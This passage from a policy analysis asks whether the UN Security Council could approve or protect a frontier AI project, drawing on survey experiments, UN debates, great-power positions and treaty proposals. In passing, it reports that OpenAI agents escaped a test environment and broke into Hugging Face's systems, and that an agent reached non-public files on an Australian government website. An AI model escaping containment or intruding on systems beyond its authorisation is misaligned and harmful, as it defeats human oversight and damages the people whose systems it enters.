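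He found the same pattern in two Japanese surveys. The Council's endorsement alone raised support by about 7 points and NATO's alone by about 16. Once NATO had approved, adding the Council's endorsement made no significant difference. This is stronger evidence than the American result because the sample was much larger and Japan is not a member of NATO.

Two of his other findings count against the information theories. Japanese respondents regarded the Council as more independent than NATO and harder to satisfy, as those theories assume, but those who held this view were not significantly more responsive to its approval. Among sceptics, who thought the United States used force unwisely, the Council's endorsement moved support by only 2 or 3 points, compared with 14 for NATO's.

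Fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 Americans Chu surveyed knew that the Council is the only body on his list that can authorize force under international law. In another American survey, he told some respondents that the intervention would need Council authorization to be legal. This lowered support when both the Council and NATO opposed the intervention, but not when NATO approved. Declaring an AI project lawful might likewise have little effect on citizens of a country whose allies already supported it.

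The results were different in Egypt, where Chu surveyed 1,839 people about an American intervention. Neither the Council's endorsement nor NATO's had a significant effect on approval, while the Arab League's raised it by almost 6 points. This is only one country, but the finding matters a good deal for the AI project, because a sponsor would want the Council's approval mainly to persuade audiences that NATO could not. Endorsements from the African Union, the Arab League or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations might win the project more support in their own regions than the Council's would.

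Chu also commissioned a poll of 103 members of the British House of Commons. Asked to choose, 47 per cent said they would be more likely to support an intervention that NATO approved and the Council did not, and 21 per cent favoured one that the Council approved and NATO did not. Politicians are closer than voters to the people who would decide how to treat an AI project. But Chu asked them directly instead of running an experiment, and British politicians have obvious reasons to favour an alliance that includes Britain.

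Chu developed his theory for humanitarian wars by democracies, and he expects social approval to matter less when a country's own security is at stake. He gives the example of a country under invasion, which would care little about getting institutional approval before defending itself. A Chinese government that expected an American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent would be in a similar position.

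### What governments say about the Council itself

Binder and Heupel studied what governments said about the Council in the General Assembly, which debates the Council's annual report each year. They coded each statement that praised or criticised the Council in every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven debates in all. On average, 43 states took part in each debate, and 117 spoke in at least one.

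Of the 1,531 statements, 73 per cent were negative. The positive share rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, the year the Council refused to authorize the invasion of Iraq. It then fell to 19 per cent in 2006 and rose to 23 per cent in 2009. Democracies, rich countries and states with a seat on the Council were less critical than other states, although negative statements outnumbered positive ones in every group.

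Some of this criticism is probably for show. Diplomats use such debates to complain, and satisfied governments have little reason to speak. Public statements still show which complaints a government expects others to share. These were mainly about procedure: who takes part in decisions, how secretive the Council is, and how far the great powers dominate it. Complaints about results came second, and governments said much less about whether the Council was exceeding its legal powers.

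This suggests that many governments would object less to the Council's authority over AI than to how the five permanent members had used it. If the United States and China settled a draft resolution in private and then rushed it to a vote, they would confirm those governments' main complaint. The sponsors could reduce this risk by publishing the text early, holding an open debate and giving countries outside the Council a role in overseeing the project.

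The study cannot show whether approval by an unpopular Council helps a project. A government may think the Council unfair and still find a resolution useful, because it can deflect criticism of a decision the government already wanted to make. Voeten's theory also requires only that governments expect one another to treat the Council's decisions as the agreed limit, not that anyone admire the Council.

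### From allied publics to a rival government

The experiments measure whether people support a war that their own country or an ally is fighting. But an AI project needs China's government to refrain from sabotage, and the average response in a Japanese survey can't be used to infer how Council approval would affect that decision.

Theories that Council approval works by conveying information are least useful for explaining its effect on permanent members, because a government learns nothing from its own vote. China's consent might reassure Indonesia, but not the Chinese government itself. China could learn something from how Russia or the elected members voted, though much less than from its own inspectors.

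Public pressure is also a weak way for Council approval to influence China's government. Chu expects public opinion to influence foreign policy more in democracies than in autocracies, and Chinese leaders would know far more about the project than their citizens did. He suggests that publics with a poor opinion of the United States, including China's, might value an international body's approval more than the Japanese do, but his results for Japanese sceptics and for Egypt give little reason to expect this of the Council's approval.

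Approval might more plausibly deter China from attacking the project by making governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America angrier about an attack, which would give China more to lose. This would work only if China cared about their reaction, they could tell who was responsible, and approval made them more willing to punish the attacker. The published experiments bear on the last condition only indirectly, because they measure support for an intervention, not willingness to punish someone who interferes with an approved activity. Voeten's theory implies that approval would make governments more willing to punish, since it marks a limit they should defend together.

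The finding most likely to apply to an AI project concerns public opinion in countries allied with the United States. If their citizens judge the project as they judge a war, Japanese public support could survive a Chinese veto but would fall sharply after a French one. The United States would therefore have to settle its allies' objections before the vote, including any objection to being left out of the project. This assumes that voters in those countries see the project as a shared effort. If they see it as a commercial rival to their own companies, even a unanimous resolution might not win their support.

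### An experiment on a rival's AI project

Researchers could test the rival's position by reversing the roles in a survey of Americans, because questions about sabotage by the government would be hard to ask in China. Respondents would read that China was about to begin a training run that might give it a decisive lead in AI. The American public would then be the rival whose acceptance the sponsor needed.

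Chance would assign each respondent one of four accounts of what happened in the Council:

1. China never asked for approval.
2. The Council approved the project, and the United States voted yes.
3. The Council approved it, and the United States abstained.
4. The United States vetoed it.

Half of each group would also read that American inspectors had permanent access to the datacentre and could help shut the run down. The other half would read that they had no access. The experiment needs this second variation because approval and inspection would probably come together in practice, and only varying them separately can show which one reassures people.

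Respondents would then say whether they would support a secret American cyberattack to ruin the training run. This would measure tolerance more directly than asking whether they like the project, since people may dislike a rival's project and still oppose attacking it. The researchers should ask former defence and intelligence officials the same questions, even if they could recruit only a few hundred.

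A second survey, in countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia, would test whether approval makes outsiders more willing to punish a saboteur. It would use the same four accounts but add that an attack had wrecked the run and that investigators had traced the attack to the United States. Respondents would say whether their government should condemn the attack, cut cooperation or do nothing.

The samples would have to be larger than in most earlier studies. Suppose that half of respondents support an attack when China never asks for approval, and that approval lowers support by 6 percentage points, the average effect Chu found for the Council in his smaller American survey. The researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group, or nearly 4,400 in each country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Detecting whether inspection changes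 the effect of approval would take several times as many.

If inspection reduced support for an attack and approval did not, Washington would do better to work on giving Chinese inspectors access than on winning a vote. If approval mattered only when the United States had voted yes, a US abstention would do little for the sponsor, even if the resolution were binding. And if approval left Americans as willing to attack as before but made Brazilians and Indonesians much more willing to punish the United States for attacking, a resolution could deter sabotage without making the project more acceptable to its rival.

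## What governments and researchers have asked of the Council on AI since 2023

Until researchers run such a survey, what governments have already said about AI at the UN is the best guide to how they would receive the American draft. The Council has held four formal meetings on AI since 2023, along with informal ones and debates on related technology. It has not adopted a resolution devoted to AI, and no member appears to have submitted a draft.

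### Four meetings without a resolution

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired the second. Between the two meetings, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a discussion of AI and hate speech under the "Arria formula", which lets members meet informally without the whole Council's agreement. At the first formal meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

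South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Council's third meeting on AI on 24 September 2025. By then Trump had returned to office and American policy had changed. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI". Nine months earlier, the United States had invited the Council to discuss AI. A sponsor planning several years ahead should therefore treat the current American position as that of one administration.

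The Council's other work on AI has been cautious. The joint statement by four members on 31 December 2025 did not address governance. *Aware but Unwired* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on AI, a format for private talks, on 2 September 2026. Nine days later, *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after reportedly tense talks, partly over its language on new technology. A text about one country's AI project would probably be much harder to negotiate, since all fifteen members at least oppose terrorism.

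France called the fourth meeting, on 23 September 2026, after agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Before the meeting, an unnamed European diplomat argued that these risks fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" because algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times). The Council would need an argument of this kind to make a finding under Article 39.

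On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Even a close ally of the United States therefore has a complaint about American AI that is unrelated to the balance of power. The sponsors of the American project would have to explain how they would prevent such intrusions and who would pay for the damage if they failed.

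Latvia held a further debate on technology and conflict when it presided over the Council in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly. Other members could quote her against a ban on sabotage that applied to every state, because such a ban would be a global rule about AI. Her remark does not bind the Council, though, and approving one project is different from regulating all of them.

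MixNews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026) reports that Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, asked for tests of AI models before release, independent evaluation and shared information about incidents. Latvia will still have a vote in 2027, and it would have little reason to support a draft resolution without those measures.

At the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an "uncontrolled race" over AI, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. His warning supports a neutral Article 39 finding about the rivalry itself. But Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may not raise the issue.

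### What the permanent members said in September 2026

Kratsios spoke for the United States again at the fourth meeting. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or constrain it "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX, a news service. He wanted international bodies to help governments share good practice and build their own expertise. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States led China in AI by a lot and would keep its lead.

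Under this policy, the United States would be unlikely to circulate the draft. It could try to seek protection without accepting control, since a government that refuses international supervision might still want other states to promise not to attack its datacentres. However, the terms most likely to win a Chinese abstention include foreign inspectors and a shared off-switch, which are forms of the international control that Kratsios rejected. For now, Washington could propose only a draft without those terms, which China would veto.

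China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. He called for more cooperation between countries, open-source software, and legal regulation of large technology companies. In the November debate, he said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide (Xinhua, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技*, 2026). He also defended every country's right to use technology peacefully and opposed technical barriers in the name of national security.

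Unlike the United States, which refused, China called for closer cooperation. But Fu spoke of the UN in general and of frameworks with broad agreement. He did not ask the Council to control frontier AI, for example by licensing or inspecting projects, a power that would apply to Chinese laboratories too.

Fu's principles could support either side of an argument over the American draft. The right to peaceful use covers a datacentre in Nevada as much as one in Guizhou, so China could not easily claim that the training run was wrong in itself. But a resolution praising one American project would look to China like approval of a monopoly. The "barriers" he complained about presumably include American export controls on AI chips, so China would probably ask for relief from them in return for abstaining. An American president who had promised to stay ahead of China would find it hard to agree to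 that.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks began with human control over it, and that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His position is closer to the American view than to the French one. If each state should decide on its own controls, Russia has little basis for objecting to American training itself. It could still object to the Council settling the matter by nine votes, because nine votes are not a consensus.

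France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and asked for the most. He said developers should not increase AI's abilities faster than people could understand, evaluate and control them. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI. If the American draft offered no such safeguards, France would have to choose between supporting its ally and keeping to the position it had just taken in public. It would be more likely to abstain than to veto the draft. The United States and Britain would then need the votes of seven of the ten elected members, even if China and Russia also abstained.

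Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave public safety to private companies. In his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), he asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing, and for stronger defences against accidents and misuse. His practical commitments lay outside the Council, in Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models with the United States and the leading companies, and in Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. These bodies could support an American project without giving China or Russia a veto, but they could not forbid anyone to interfere with it.

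### What Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked for

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were among those who briefed the Council in September. Their companies might build the system in the American draft, but neither man asked the Council to approve a project.

According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested evaluation systems that keep pace with AI, and common standards for testing whether a model might be misused or escape control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for verification and for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

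Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted democratic processes and governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions, and said this would require international cooperation. He was asking for outside authority, but not clearly for that of the Security Council, where China, which has no competitive national elections, holds a veto. OpenAI had told reporters the day before that Altman would also ask world leaders to adopt benchmarks for what AI can do and how well companies guard against its dangers.

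Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions, and he called for licences for frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to continue, describing the race as "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". If he is right, approving the leading project would reward the conduct that created the danger. A sponsor could answer that one supervised project could end the race, but this would work only if the resolution stopped the other projects.

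Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, including between a few countries and everyone else. He favoured open-source models and better disclosure of incidents. A single American project that kept its model secret would worsen the inequality he described.

| Request | Who made it | What the Council could do |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Add AI explicitly to the duties in Resolution 1540 |
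| Common tests for dangerous abilities | Amodei; Altman asked for benchmarks | Recommend a test that another body had written |
| Reports of serious incidents | Amodei, Delangue and Rinkēvičs | Require states to report, if no permanent member objected |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Require each state to license developers on its territory |

The ban on biological weapons would be the easiest to adopt, because the permanent members would give up almost nothing. It would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, and it would overlap with much of Punzi's proposal to widen that resolution. A vote for the ban would therefore be little evidence of how members would vote on a frontier project.

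Common tests would be more useful to a sponsor. If many governments agreed on a test before the American training run and the finished system passed it, the United States could cite a standard it had not written alone. The Council could also welcome the test without naming any country's project, which would be easier for China to accept. However, such tests would not ease a rival's fear of domination.

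### What the General Assembly's votes suggest

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, according to the UN. The vote to appoint the experts in February 2026 was not unanimous. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (AP, 2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with China and Russia.

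The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also objected to how the UN had chosen the panel's members. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with like-minded nations instead. China and Russia can veto Security Council resolutions, so this objection would also apply to the Council.

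Lovelace's statement would be awkward for an American government that later sought the Council's approval, because other delegates could ask why the UN was competent to approve American AI but not to study it. Washington's vote against the panel's membership would also make it harder to reassure outsiders, since the panel is the most obvious UN body to assess a project's safety claims.

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft by a narrower margin, 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The committee deals with economic questions and includes every member state. Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

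The draft supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and leaves out military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and helping development, but its source is a Russian diplomat, who had an interest in making the objections look selfish.

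In February, nearly every state that voted supported a UN scientific panel, regardless of the US position. In November, only 79 of the 178 states that voted or abstained (about 44 per cent) supported the Russian text, although it backed the same panel. Some governments may have disliked the sponsors more than the contents. The votes show wide support for some UN role in AI, but neither shows a majority against an American project as such.

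The wording on monopoly could still hurt the American draft. If the full Assembly adopts it, China could tell the Council that UN members had already rejected the concentration of AI in a few hands. That would give hesitant elected members a respectable reason to abstain. The United States could reduce the problem by including foreign partners and promising access to the finished system, provided the promise was specific enough for ministers in Brazil or India to defend at home.

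Large majorities have also failed to overcome the major powers in other forums. Global Issues reports that around 100 countries tried and failed in November 2026 to start negotiations in Geneva on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are much easier to describe than superintelligence, and governments have been discussing them for over a decade.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

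The United States and China have meanwhile begun talking to each other directly about AI. Before Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At the meeting, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day, the US government announced a channel for such incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

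The different meanings of "superintelligence" could become a legal problem. At the Council, Kratsios used the word for the technology that American companies are already developing, while Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for something far more capable. A resolution that protected "the development of superintelligence" might therefore cover one training run or the whole American AI industry. China would have good reason to refuse the term unless the text defined it.

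Direct talks have advantages over the Council for Washington and Beijing. Russia cannot veto an agreement between them, the agreement does not need nine votes, and they can discuss intelligence that neither would reveal to thirteen other states. An incident channel might also prevent a war more effectively than words of welcome. If an American training run failed for no apparent reason, Washington could ask Beijing about it before deciding that China was responsible. Beijing might lie, but if it had not attacked, it would have a chance to say so.

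The bilateral talks offer much less to everyone else. India, Brazil and the European Union have no seat in them, and an understanding between two presidents may end when either leaves office. It would also not bind Russia or any other state able to attack a datacentre. A Council resolution could extend the bargain to those states, with the terms settled beforehand, as they were for Iran in 2015. The talks compete with the Council for now, but they may be the only realistic way to reach a resolution that neither country would veto.

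### What researchers have proposed

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed that the Council approve a particular frontier AI project. Researchers' designs for international projects generally rely on agreements between the participating states. Some proposals that do involve the Council would have it restrict AI.

The design closest to a Council-approved project is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other development. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis leave aside whether governments would accept this and what rules would enforce it.

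A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed outside MAGIC could lawfully host a rival laboratory. The Council could fill part of that gap by extending the moratorium to that country under Chapter VII, and it could also forbid attacks on the consortium. But the resolution would have to stop the national programmes of the United States and China, and either could veto it, so it would pass only if both preferred a share in MAGIC to a chance of winning alone.

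Other researchers have proposed limits without a joint project. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the training of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power and provide for further negotiations on an agency to enforce it. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, stop dangerous research and track AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

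If either treaty came into force, the United States would probably need an exemption for a large training run. It would then be asking China to waive limits that both countries had just accepted.

Arms-control treaties often let parties refer serious violations to the Council, and an AI treaty might do the same. The record with biological weapons is discouraging. Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets any party complain to the Council. In 2022 Russia used it to accuse the United States of supporting illegal military work in Ukrainian laboratories, and proposed a resolution that would have set up an investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the resolution, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the ten elected members abstained.

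Russia's evidence was weak, so the result may have been right. But the United States could have vetoed the investigation even if the evidence had been strong. China could expect a veto too if it complained to the Council that the American AI project had broken its terms, so it would want any inspectorate to be able to act on a violation without going back to the Council.

Simon Cleobury, an arms-control specialist, suggested a more modest role in 2023: a Council resolution could endorse pledges that states had made about military AI. The Council did something similar in Resolution 984 of April 1995, when it took note "with appreciation" of statements by the five permanent members about not using nuclear weapons against states that had given them up under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each government wrote its own promise, and the Council did not make the promises binding.

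This method could suit frontier AI better than approval of a project. The United States might pledge not to use its system against China's nuclear forces, and China might pledge not to sabotage American training runs. The Council could welcome both pledges without either country endorsing the other's project. The two governments have made matching statements before, in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither country wanted to hand the decision to a machine. A promise not to sabotage a rival's project would be much harder to keep, and nobody could easily check it.

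In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill compared ways of organising an international AI project. He judged that a project led by the UN would have more legitimacy than one led by a coalition of states, but would be more exposed to stalemate in the Council. That risk would grow with every decision left to the Council, such as the project's budget, its director or each large training run. A coalition that obtained one resolution at the start and then governed itself would face only one vote, but other countries would have less reason to expect any influence over it later.

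### Whether a sponsor should ask

The best argument for going to the Council is that only the Council could make an American deal with China binding on every other state that might attack. A public debate would also require the United States to state the project's purpose, and other governments could later hold it to that statement.

The companies' own conduct is another reason. After the intrusions of 2026, few governments are likely to accept a developer's word that its systems are under control. A resolution that required inspections and incident reporting would let the developer point to outside checks. But the United States could get many of the same checks much faster from allied institutes such as Britain's.

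The Council's slowness is a serious drawback. It first met formally on AI in July 2023, but its informal expert group on technology did not meet until 18 November 2026. Latvia and Greece set up the group, and Greece leaves the Council at the end of 2026. The Stimson Center observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram. The Council can act within days in a crisis, as it did after the attacks of September 2001, but its members then already understood what terrorism was and broadly agreed that they wanted to stop it.

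The Council also has little ability of its own to judge whether a frontier system is safe. Kratsios told it in September, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was arguing against global regulation, but the point applies equally to approval. If the Council endorsed the American project based on an American safety report, China would learn nothing from the endorsement, and a later accident would embarrass every government that voted for it.

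Asking the Council for approval early could leave the United States worse off than not asking. The United States would have to explain why it had abandoned its opposition to a UN role, and China could use the debate to demand inspection of American laboratories without offering to open its own. The United States would do better to settle inspection and the treatment of sabotage with China first, then show the terms to France, Britain and the elected members before circulating a draft resolution. If the talks failed, it could still build the project with allies, without having given China the chance to veto it in public.
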